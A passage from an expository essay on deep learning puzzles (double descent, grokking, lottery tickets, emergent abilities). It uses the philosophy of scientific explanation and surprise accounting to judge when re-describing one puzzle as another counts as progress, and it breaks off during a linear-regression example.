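# When explaining one deep learning puzzle by another counts as progress

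## Four deep learning puzzles and what it means to explain one by another

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks, large mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers, on examples. It has succeeded without much theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory to arrive but concede that practitioners still find their methods largely by trial and error. Researchers have collected behaviours that contradict what they expected of neural networks, and they often explain one by saying that it is really another. Some of these explanations have moved research forward, while others have only changed the vocabulary. Telling them apart takes a rough idea of how training works and what the behaviours are, and some care about what it can mean to say that one behaviour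 is really another.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input (such as the pixels of a handwritten digit) into an output (the digit's name) through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start at small random values, so the first outputs are meaningless. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and a procedure called gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss.

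The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* illustrates this with a single weight. At a value of 0.3 the loss is 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 raises the loss to 0.6, and lowering it to 0.25 lowers the loss to 0.4, so the weight should come down. Trying out every weight separately would take far too long in a real network, but calculus gives the slope of the loss for all of them at once. The rule for each weight w is

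w ← w − η·g

where g is the slope and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. In the textbook's example the slope is about 2, and a learning rate of 0.01 would move the weight from 0.3 to 0.28. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time.

The examples that drive these adjustments form the training set. A low loss on them proves little, because a large enough network can memorise almost anything. Shuffling the labels on a collection of digits leaves nothing to learn, yet the training loss still falls. Researchers therefore check the network on examples held back from training, called the test set. (Many also keep a separate validation set for choosing settings, a distinction that matters in practice but not for the puzzles below.) Good performance on unseen examples is called generalisation. Overfitting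 occurs when the network learns accidents of the training set that do not hold elsewhere, so its test performance worsens while its training performance keeps improving.

Two more terms come up constantly. The weight norm is a single number for the overall size of a network's weights: square them all, add up the squares and take the square root. Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Many explanations use a small norm as a stand-in for simplicity, since networks with smaller weights tend to compute smoother functions. Weight decay is a training rule that keeps the norm down by shrinking every weight slightly at each step:

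w ← (1 − λ)·w − η·g

with λ a small positive number. Any weight that the training examples do not keep pushing away from zero fades exponentially.

*Deep Learning with Python* describes weight decay as mathematically the same as L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter worked out when this is true in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). Under plain gradient descent, the two methods take identical steps if the strength of the penalty equals the weight decay rate λ divided by the learning rate. They differ under Adam, a popular variant that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients. Adam also rescales the penalty's effect, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under true weight decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds gradient descent with momentum,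 which carries over part of each previous step, to the cases where the equivalence fails. The textbook equivalence therefore holds under a clearly stated condition, which few of the claims about the puzzles below have.

### The four puzzles

**Double descent.** As researchers train larger networks on the same data, test error first falls, then rises, then falls again, often below its earlier low. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where a model becomes just able to fit every training example. A similar second fall can appear when a single network trains for longer. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, but Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to an experiment from 1989. Double descent contradicts the standard teaching that test error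 follows a U-shape, with the best model somewhere between too simple and too complex, and that a model with no training error is too complex. Textbooks have not agreed on a replacement. *Deep Learning with Python* still recommends a compromise between too little capacity and too much, whereas the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that enlarging a model can often improve it even after it fits its training data perfectly.

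**Grokking.** Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic. The networks soon fitted every training entry, but for a very long time they did no better than chance on the missing ones. Then, with no change to the training procedure, they began to get those right too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Practitioners had expected test performance to follow training performance fairly closely, and the usual advice was to stop training once overfitting set in, which here would have meant stopping before the networks generalised.

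**Lottery tickets.** Engineers had long known that they could prune a trained network, deleting most of its weights, without harming its accuracy. They also believed that the pruned network would train badly if restarted from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that the pruned network learned as well as the full one if they reset each surviving weight to the exact value it had before training, but lost that advantage if they used new random values. A lottery ticket is a subnetwork of this kind. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but had not tested, that ordinary training works by seeking out and training a subset of weights with good starting values. Anyone who explains grokking as the search for a lottery ticket needs something like this conjecture, because the experiments showed only that tickets exist.

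**Emergent abilities.** In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered tasks on which small language models scored no better than guessing and larger ones abruptly scored far better. Until then, the best-known regularity about language models was that their loss falls smoothly as they grow, which lets researchers forecast a large model's loss from a few small models. Wei and colleagues concluded that some of the abilities people care about can't be forecast this way.

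### Re-descriptions and bridge statements

A re-description is the claim that one of these behaviours is a case of another, or of some process that they share. Examples are the claims that grokking is double descent, that grokking is the search for a lottery ticket, and that emergent abilities are an effect of scoring. Such claims are easy to make. Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking, noticed that the test loss in their runs rose and then fell a second time, and they called this "double descent". A re-description is mere relabelling if it gives the puzzle a new name but adds nothing to what we could already say.

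A workable claim usually differs from a slogan in having a bridge statement, a sentence or formula matching a quantity in one puzzle to a quantity in the other. Loshchilov and Hutter's condition on weight decay is a good example because it matches penalty strength to λ divided by the learning rate. A bridge statement for grokking and double descent would have to identify, among other things, what in one long training run corresponds to network size across a series of models.

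Precision alone is not enough, however. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "unified theory". Jeffares and van der Schaar, who doubt that most of these puzzles trouble anyone in practice, rounded the weights of networks that displayed double descent and grokking, counted how many were prime, and found that the count tracked test performance in both cases. The correspondence is exact and anyone can compute it. But they fitted it to curves they already had, and nobody would expect it to hold for another network or help an engineer decide what to change.

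### Four things a re-description may claim

Even with a bridge statement, a re-description may amount to any of four different claims, which researchers in older sciences have had more time to distinguish.

One is that the two behaviours are the same. Benjamin Franklin held that lightning is the same electricity that a rubbed glass globe produces in a laboratory. In his letter on the kite experiment, which appears in Bigelow and Franklin's *Benjamin Franklin Experiments With Electricity* (2013), he argues that what comes down the wet string of a kite will charge a jar, set spirits alight and do everything else that electricity from the globe does. Knowing that two things are the same is very useful, because all that people know about one then applies to the other. According to *Franklin and the Kite* (2013), Franklin had reasoned even before the experiment that because pointed metal silently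 draws off charge in the laboratory, a pointed rod on a roof ought to do the same to a thundercloud, or at least lead the stroke safely into the ground.

Sharing a cause is a weaker relation. The same virus causes chickenpox, a contagious illness that covers a child in spots, and shingles, which breaks out decades later as a painful band on one side of the body. In between, the virus lies dormant in the nerves. A doctor cannot work out the course of shingles from that of chickenpox, but can say that a person who has never carried the virus will get neither.

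Two behaviours can also obey the same mathematics with no cause in common. The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Linear Systems and Review* gives the equation for a mass m on a spring as

m·x″ + γm·x′ + mω₀²·x = F(t)

where x is the displacement, x′ and x″ are its speed and acceleration, γ measures friction, ω₀ is the frequency at which the mass swings if left alone, and F is the push from outside. The charge q in a simple electrical circuit follows

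L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = V(t)

which is the same equation with other letters. Here the bridge statement is complete: charge stands for displacement, the coil's inductance L for mass, the resistance R for friction, the capacitor's 1/C for the stiffness of the spring, and the voltage V for the push. Whoever has solved the spring has solved the circuit, including the frequency at which it resonates. Yet oiling the spring does nothing whatever to the circuit.

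Finally, two things may only look alike. Heartburn and a heart attack can both cause a burning pain in the chest, and people regularly mistake one for the other. An antacid treats heartburn, but a patient who takes it during a heart attack loses time that may be vital.

"Grokking is double descent" could carry any of these meanings, and each has different implications. If the two are the same, any change that flattens the peak in double descent should, when translated by the bridge statement, also shorten the delay in grokking. If they share a cause, some factor must affect both when an experimenter changes it, although other changes may affect only one. If they share their mathematics, one formula should fit both curves, but an experiment on one need not affect the other. If they merely look alike, the plots of both show test performance improving after a stretch in which further effort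 seemed pointless. A paper that only sets two similar curves side by side establishes this likeness but does not establish a common cause.

### Why it matters which one is meant

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes that people treat the feeling of understanding something as a signal to stop thinking about it. The signal is useful because nobody has time to investigate everything fully, but it can come too early. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic scores, but the feeling can mislead people even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Neatly re-describing one puzzle as another produces this feeling because it leaves one puzzle instead of two, and the remaining one already has a literature. The website Meaningness describes a related finding by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, whose subjects overestimated how well they knew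 how things work, but not how well they knew how to do things. That is some reason to trust an explanation more once somebody has used it to do something.

Nguyen also discusses J. D. Trout, who thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by its predictions. Nguyen grants that this may suit a research community working over generations, but not a person with little time who must decide what to look into next. Researchers are in both positions, because their field can wait to see whether the predictions hold, but a researcher choosing this year's project may well drop a question because a re-description seems to have answered it.

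Safety, as well as research time, may depend on this. Simon and colleagues count safety among the reasons for wanting a theory of deep learning, since governments can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A developer might argue that, because emergent abilities are only an effect of scoring, its next model will not suddenly acquire a dangerous skill. If that re-description is right about the skill, finer measurements on smaller models should give warning of it. But if researchers have confirmed the re-description only for a few arithmetic tasks, and the dangerous skill just resembles those, the argument gives no protection.

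Philosophers of science have long asked what an explanation must do beyond producing the feeling of one, and their answers give the checks their grounds. The checks themselves, in order, are these:

1. Does the puzzle survive a change in how one draws the plot? Double descent is the test case.
2. Does it survive a change in the scoring? Here the case is emergent abilities.
3. Does the link between two puzzles add anything to what researchers knew about each? This is where "grokking is double descent" has to prove itself.
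4. Does the explanation yield a new prediction, meaning a result that follows from it and that nobody used in building it? One account of grokking, in which two circuits (parts of a network that each carry out an identifiable computation) compete, offers a chance to find out.
5. Does an intervention, an experiment that changes the supposed cause and holds the rest fixed, favour the explanation over its rivals? Grokking has several.
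6. Can anyone build something on it, as many hoped to do with lottery tickets?
7. Does it hold for large models as well as for the small ones in which researchers usually study these puzzles?
8. Does it answer a question that matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend?

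## What the philosophy of explanation asks for

Philosophers have no agreed account of explanation, but most of their accounts respond to one proposal. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips before it rises because the heat reaches the glass first and widens the tube. When the mercury warms up, it expands more than the glass did, and rises. The dip and the rise follow logically from the laws by which the two materials expand and conduct heat, together with the facts about this thermometer.

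### Deriving a puzzle from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. It must logically entail a description of the event, contain at least one general law needed to derive that description, be testable, and be true. They added that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so anyone who had known the laws and circumstances in time could have predicted the event. By this standard, a burst tyre does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the tyre alone.

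The logician W. S. Jevons argued that explaining means pointing out resemblances, as when astronomers find that shooting stars are pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this identity explains nothing until one adds the laws by which friction produces heat and light. Similarly, "grokking is double descent" can explain grokking only if researchers have laws of double descent to apply to it. If they have only seen the double descent curve many times, grokking remains as puzzling as before.

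They also pointed out that we explain a sentence describing a phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. "Test accuracy leapt late in training" and "test loss improved gradually" can both be true of the same network, and an explanation of the first might not explain the second. This is why the checks on plots and scoring come first.

Some true generalisations are not laws. If a basket holds only red apples, "every apple in this basket is red" is true, but it does not explain why any of them is red. A coined word can make such a generalisation look like a law. Hempel and Oppenheim invented the word "ferple" for anything that is either an apple in that basket or a sample of ferric oxide. "Everything ferple is red" is true and sounds like a law that covers two very different things. They wanted to allow only words whose meaning does not depend on particular objects, but conceded that they could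 not define this class precisely. A term coined to cover both grokking and double descent may be another "ferple", even if researchers can make true statements about everything it covers.

The best-known objection to their account concerns a flagpole, and Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, retell it in a discussion of what machine learning would need for scientific discovery. The length s of the shadow follows from the height h of the pole and the angle θ of the sun above the horizon:

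s = h / tan θ

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow, and both derivations meet the four conditions, but the shadow does not explain the height. A formula linking a network's weight norm to its test error would raise the same difficulty. We could calculate either from the other, and we could not tell from a perfect fit which one depends on the other, or whether both depend on something else.

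### Fewer facts to accept

A falling barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't help them understand it. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argued from such cases that people can have good reason to expect something without understanding it. He also rejected the popular idea that explaining means reducing the unfamiliar to the familiar. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but don't know how they work, and physicists routinely explain familiar things, such as reflected light, by much stranger ones.

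Friedman proposed instead that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts people must accept without explanation. The kinetic theory treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. If it explained only the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, he thought, scientists would merely have replaced one brute fact with another. But it also explains how fast gases diffuse and how much heat they absorb, and the same laws of mechanics explain the orbits of planets and the fall of stones.

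The proposal needs a way of counting facts, because otherwise four laws joined by "and" could count as one. Friedman's solution is to count laws by the evidence for them. Two laws are independently acceptable if there can be sufficient grounds for accepting one that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. The size of a set of laws is the number of laws in the smallest equivalent set whose members don't split into independently acceptable parts. A law explains its consequences if adding it to them makes the set smaller in this sense. Joining four laws with "and" doesn't explain them, because the result still splits into four. The laws of mechanics do explain them, because they replace the four with fewer laws.

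This also answers an old complaint that science only replaces one puzzle with another. Friedman conceded that the explanatory fact may itself be a mystery, but understanding still grows if the total number of mysteries falls.

Re-describing one puzzle as another often doesn't reduce the number of facts a researcher has to accept. Before the re-description, the researcher accepts that networks grok and that they show double descent. Afterwards, the researcher accepts double descent and a bridge statement linking it to grokking, which is still two. The re-description reduces the number only if there are separate grounds for the bridge statement, or if further findings follow from it.

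Philip Kitcher objected that under Friedman's definition only laws that cannot be split can explain anything, although scientists often combine several, as when they derive the planets' orbits from Newton's laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. Evolutionary biologists, for example, reuse one pattern many times: the ancestors had a certain trait, the trait is heritable, nothing intervened to change it, and so the descendants have it. For Kitcher, the best set of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

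Taken literally, this favors the trivial pattern "P, therefore P", which yields every accepted fact from a single form of argument. Kitcher therefore also required patterns to be stringent, meaning that they strictly limit what may fill their blanks. The biologists' pattern is fairly stringent, because using it requires showing that the trait is heritable and that the ancestors had it. "The network eventually found a simpler solution" is not stringent unless one says in advance how to measure simplicity, because otherwise it fits any improvement in test performance.

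The flagpole example is a problem for this account too. Kitcher answered that people explain the sizes of things by how they came about, and that deriving sizes from shadows would add a second pattern that fails for anything in the dark. But an astronomer can use the equations of mechanics to calculate last year's positions of the planets from next year's, using the same pattern as for the reverse calculation. Counting patterns therefore cannot account for why next year's positions do not explain last year's.

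Margaret Morrison went further and argued that unifying phenomena is often different from explaining them. Her main example is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light. Maxwell first imagined a mechanical medium of spinning vortices, then replaced it with general equations that did not specify an underlying mechanism. This generality let the equations unify the three subjects, but it also meant that they did not show how electromagnetic effects come about. A defender of unification can reply that learning that light is an electromagnetic wave explains a good deal, whatever the wave is made of. Still, Morrison's point fits the spring and the electrical circuit, which share an equation that does not specify what either is made of.

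### What a bridge statement has to do

Ernest Nagel studied reduction, in which one theory absorbs another. He held that a reduction must derive the laws of the old theory from the new one and connect any term that occurs only in the old theory to terms of the new. The connecting statements became known as bridge laws.

The gas law shows why a derivation needs them. By working out how hard molecules hit the walls of a container, physicists can show that

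p·V = (2/3)·N·E

where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules and E their average energy of motion. The law they want to explain is

p·V = N·k·T

where T is the temperature and k a fixed constant. Temperature does not occur in the first formula, and no amount of algebra will put it there. The bridge law E = (3/2)·k·T supplies it, and the gas law follows in one step. A slogan such as "heat is motion" would not have been enough, because the derivation needs the factor of 3/2.

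Nagel's critics noticed that scientists can rarely derive old laws exactly from new ones. Galileo held that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that gravity weakens with height, by about 0.3 per cent at 10 kilometres, so it strictly contradicts Galileo's law. Kenneth Schaffner answered that scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory, which must closely resemble the original. He could not say in general how closely, so anyone could abuse the idea by "correcting" a puzzle until it fits. Newton's correction was legitimate because people could measure it. If a researcher derives from double descent a slightly different grokking curve from the one in the literature, the equivalent test is to look for the difference in new training runs.

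Whether a bridge law states an identity or a correlation also matters. If the temperature of a gas is the same thing as the average energy of motion of its molecules, nobody needs to explain why the two go together. If they were separate things that always rose and fell together, the correlation would be another fact to explain, and by Friedman's count little would have been gained.

### Changing the cause and naming the parts

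In James Woodward's view, a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, by describing what would follow from an intervention. On this account, the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, because sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, while lengthening the shadow by waiting for evening does not change the pole's height. Likewise, the barometer's reading does not explain the storm, because jamming the needle would not stop it.

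Explanations also differ in how well they hold up when conditions change. A relation that holds at many settings of a machine helps answer more questions than one that holds at a single setting. Critics object that Woodward's account is circular, because he defines an intervention as a certain kind of cause and then uses interventions to say what causes are. He accepts this and replies that he is clarifying causal claims, not translating them into something else. For deep learning, a practical difficulty matters more than the circularity. Anyone can rerun a small network with one setting changed, but that change usually affects several things. A researcher who raises weight decay to lower the norm, for example, may also alter the speed of learning.

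Other philosophers think that even reliable answers to all such questions leave out how the effect comes about. Carl Craver and other mechanists hold that an explanation should identify the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they are organised. Craver warns against what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "activate" in neuroscience, which seem to describe a mechanism but stand in for one that hasn't been found yet. Writing about neural networks often uses "memorises", "discovers structure" and "undergoes a phase transition" in the same way.

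Jeffares and van der Schaar show that a demand for mechanism can go too far. Given any neural network's weights and an input, researchers can already calculate each intermediate value, the output, the loss and the next change to every weight. In one sense this is a perfect mechanistic account of grokking, and it predicts everything. But it is useless for most purposes because it contains no general principle that applies to other networks. Mechanists need to say which details to leave out, and the choice depends on the question they are trying to answer.

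### Repairs and new predictions

When an observation contradicts a theory, its supporters can nearly always add an assumption that removes the conflict. As Jeffares and van der Schaar recount, Karl Popper criticised assumptions that restore agreement with experiment but have no testable consequences of their own, and he called for hypotheses that keep a theory open to refutation.

In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier twice tried what looks like the same repair to Newtonian astronomy, and it worked only once. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, he proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. When Mercury also strayed, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

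Both proposals were testable, so Popper's rule does not separate them. Imre Lakatos suggested judging a whole series of theories instead. A research programme makes progress if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It degenerates if it only explains facts after others have found them. Critics usually object that this judgement comes late, since nobody in 1860 could have known that the search for Vulcan would fail. Lakatos's standard is therefore more useful for assessing what a line of work has achieved than for deciding whether to join it.

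Philosophers also disagree about what makes a prediction new. On one view, a prediction is new if the observation was not used to build the explanation, even if the observation came first. Most physicists give Einstein's general theory of relativity a great deal of credit for explaining Mercury's odd motion, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century, because Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it. The theory would get no credit for Mercury if a prediction had to precede the observation. In deep learning, it is hard for readers to judge whether an explanation was built to fit a result, because a researcher can try twenty measures overnight and publish only the one that tracks the curve.

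### Explanations that are only names

In a comedy by Molière, an aspiring doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it contains a dormitive virtue, which means a power to put people to sleep. This answer fails Hempel and Oppenheim's second condition because it includes no law beyond the fact it is meant to explain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, thinks that "emergence" now often plays this role. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he objects to using the noun as an explanation, as in "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon". Accepting this statement doesn't help anyone make new predictions, and the hypothesis has no internal parts to reason about. He accepts the verb in "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", because that statement is backed by a detailed physical theory that people can judge on its merits. Yudkowsky recommends deleting "emergent"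 from a sentence to see whether anything changes, or replacing it with "magic". He makes the same complaint about vitalism, the theory that a special force animates living matter. A believer feels that the force explains why a hand moves, but can't use it to work out whether the hand gives off heat or absorbs it.

Hempel and Oppenheim had made much the same criticism of vital forces. They objected that vitalists had no laws for the force and no way to test claims about it. They did not object to its being invisible, since gravitational fields are invisible too, but physicists have laws for the strength of those fields and ways to test claims about them.

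*Is Emergence Magic?* (2025) criticizes Yudkowsky for attacking careless users of the word "emergence" instead of its leading philosophical defenders. The word can also rule something out. Calling the order in a beehive emergent denies that the queen directs it, which somebody might have believed. Hempel and Oppenheim themselves found a legitimate use for the term by defining a property of a whole as emergent relative to a stated theory and a stated list of facts about its parts, if the property can't be derived from them. Emergence then reflects the limits of what people know at a given time, and may vanish when a better theory arrives. They rejected the idea that some properties can never be predicted before somebody has seen them, pointing out that Mendeleev predicted germanium and its properties in 1871, fifteen years before its discovery. The "emergent abilities" of language models fit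 the relative definition fairly well, because the phrase describes a failure to forecast the abilities and doesn't explain that failure.

A name that explains nothing may still be useful to researchers. "Dormitive virtue" at least places the cause of sleep in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations. That gives chemists something to look for, and Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century. Biologists used the word "gene" for decades before they knew what genes were made of. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that an incomplete explanation can indicate where further research should go. So a re-description with gaps is not necessarily relabelling, but it becomes relabelling when its users treat the name as the answer and cannot say what finding would fill the gap.

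### What is wrong with the prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar offer a theory that the number of primes among a network's rounded weights accounts for both double descent and grokking. It is a useful test of all these standards because everyone agrees that it is silly. For comic effect, they also suggest a mechanism in which hidden arithmetic patterns in the data might make training favour prime-valued weights.

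Neither 0 nor 1 is a prime, so a weight has to reach about 1.5 before it can round to a prime. In the grokking experiment, nearly all the weights start close to zero and grow later in training, around when test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, the size of the weights matters too, and larger networks also have more weights to count. The size of the weights is a confounder, a third factor that produces a correlation between two things that do not affect each other.

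The theory is precise and has other strengths. The pattern held up when averaged over ten random starting points, so it was not a fluke of a single run. The theory applies one quantity to two puzzles, which might impress someone who judges unification carelessly, and that quantity can be computed without looking at the test answers. The theory is also testable in Popper's sense, since an engineer could discourage prime-valued weights during training and see what happened, though Jeffares and van der Schaar expect this to be fruitless.

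The explanation by primes provides no derivation, because no law leads from primes to test error. It does not reduce the number of brute facts either, since someone who accepts it has to believe separately that primes track performance in double descent and that they do so in grokking. It also fails Woodward's test. If a neuron passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, as many do, and has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 8, then a positive input x comes out as 24x. Doubling the first weight to 6 and halving the second to 4 still gives 24x. The network computes the same function, so its test performance is unchanged, but the number of primes has dropped from one to zero.

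The same change lowers the norm of the two weights from about 8.5 to 7.2. The weight norm alone therefore does not determine how well a network performs at a given moment, although it may still affect how training continues. Finding the confounder rules out a bad theory but does not supply a good one. Jeffares and van der Schaar similarly warn that replacing the primes with the size of the weights may not produce a useful explanation either.

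### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to put the trade-off between simplicity and fit into numbers. The method, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out, charges an explanation for what it assumes as well as for what it leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

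An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10.

ARC's example is a logical circuit with eight inputs, each either true or false. It is built from AND gates, which output true if both inputs are true, OR gates, which output true if at least one input is true, and NOT gates, which reverse their input. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs true for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without any explanation, that is as surprising as a coin landing heads 256 times in a row.

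One might first notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to state because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three times out of four, so 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits, remain. The circuit also has two halves, and the NOT gates in one half follow a regular pattern relative to those in the other. Stating this pattern takes 15 more bits and raises the chance of "true" only to 0.78125. Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating that takes 7 bits and completes the explanation, because the two halves always give opposite outputs and so one of them is always true.

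| What one has noticed | Cost in bits | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row supports the defence of placeholders. The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, so a strict judge would have called it worthless, but the full explanation builds on it.

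Bridge statements take bits too. Suppose, with invented figures, that separate complete explanations of double descent and grokking take 30 bits each. A 10-bit bridge statement that turns the first into the second reduces the total from 60 bits to 40. But if every new network needs its own adjustment to the bridge, the bridge's length soon passes 30 bits, and two separate explanations would be shorter. In the primes example, knowing the size of the weights makes the count unsurprising but leaves the two curves as surprising as before.

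Surprise accounting has limits. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate, and there is no agreed way to decide what the alternatives are for a real network. The method also ignores the direction of explanation, since deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow need not take more bits than the reverse. It is also very hard to carry out. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) gives a full account, totalling about 40 bits, of a network with 10 weights that compares two numbers, but ARC's researchers had been unable to do the same for a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Nobody can calculate the total for grokking in this way, so for now the method serves mainly as a reminder that assumptions count against an explanation.

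### A checklist for re-descriptions

These accounts give each of the eight checks a standard for passing.

1. Write down exactly what the explanation is supposed to explain, including what is on each axis, and then redraw the plot with other reasonable quantities. The puzzle passes if it is still there.
2. Do the same with the scoring. If a finer score removes the jump, the explanation has to be about the score.
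3. State the bridge statement and count the facts one must accept with it and without it. The link passes if it yields something about one puzzle that researchers had not learned by studying that puzzle alone.
4. List the results that went into building the explanation and look for one that did not. It should be a result that could easily have turned out differently.
5. Change the supposed cause in a way that leaves the causes proposed by rival explanations alone. Replace each filler term with a part of the network and what that part does, or admit that there is a gap.
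6. Name something that people can now build or control because of the explanation.
7. Find out how far the relation holds as the network, the data and the training method change. A finding from one small network may be no more of a law than the colour of the apples in the basket.
8. Write down the question that alignment needs answered and see whether the explanation answers that question or a neighbouring one.

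An explanation may pass some of these and fail others, partly because the philosophers behind them want different things. The sharpest conflict is between unification and causal detail. Heat a liquid under pressure towards its critical temperature, and the difference in density between liquid and vapour vanishes in proportion to

(T_c − T)^β

where T is the temperature, T_c the critical temperature and β about 0.33. Certain magnets lose their magnetism on heating by the same formula with the same β. Physicists explain this by showing that most facts about the molecules or atoms make no difference to β. For Friedman this is explanation at its best, and adding the details would spoil it. But an engineer who wants a magnet that survives greater heat needs to raise T_c, which depends on exactly those details. If somebody shows that grokking and double descent share their mathematics in this way,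 check 3 may go very well and check 5 badly, and neither result cancels the other.

Prediction can also require less than intervention. A developer who only wants a warning before a model acquires a dangerous skill could use any measurement that reliably changes first, as a barometer does before a storm, even if it has nothing to do with the cause. A developer who wants to prevent the skill would need to know something about what causes it.

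Schaffner and Popper also conflict, because Schaffner lets researchers correct their description of a puzzle so that they can derive it, and Popper distrusts such adjustments. One compromise is to allow the correction but count it as support only after someone has confirmed it on networks that weren't used to arrive at it.

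## First check whether the plot makes the puzzle, as with double descent

A plot of double descent usually shows test error against the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts (the weights, in a neural network). The second fall in error surprises people because they treat the parameter count as a measure of complexity. If the count measures complexity badly, the curve may not conflict with the textbook U-shape.

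### From handwritten digits to deep networks

Belkin and colleagues explicitly equated a model's capacity with its number of parameters. Their clearest example was a model that passes each image through a set of fixed random functions, or features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. They trained it on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, just enough to fit every image, the model could not classify new digits at all. With many more features, it beat the best of the small models. They saw a similar curve in a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. Its interpolation threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, because it had to fit ten outputs for each digit.

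They proposed that larger models contain more functions that fit the data perfectly, including smoother ones, and that training favours those with a small norm. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the norm was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother. They only conjectured that training also favours small norms in networks where every weight is trained.

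In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern deep networks. As *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) recounts, they trained versions of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 15 per cent of the training images mislabelled ("label noise"). The peak appeared as the networks grew wider, and also as a single network trained for longer. Nakkiran's team accounted for both with a quantity they called effective model complexity, roughly the number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this quantity, and the peak comes where it equals the number of training examples. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, call this account intuitive but descriptive,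 and hard to test directly.

*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran's team found double descent most prominent when they added label noise, and weaker when they stopped training early. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that noise strengthens the peak and moves it towards larger models. It adds that deep networks do not always have a peak at the threshold.

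### Why the error peaks in linear regression

Linear regression has the same peak, and the mathematics of that case is fully worked out. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two features, the true weights are 1 and 1, and the two training examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The right answers are 2 and 2.1, but noise has changed the second to 2.2. The only weights that fit both examples are 0 and 2. An error of 0.1 in one answer has put each weight off by 1, because the examples are so alike that fitting a small change in one answer requires a large change in the weights.

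Now add an irrelevant third feature, whose value is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the data. The set with the smallest norm is about 0.995, 1.005 and 0.1. The irrelevant feature has absorbed the noise, the other weights are nearly right, and the norm has fallen from 2 to 1.42. Gradient descent also reaches this minimum-norm solution if all the weights start at zero.

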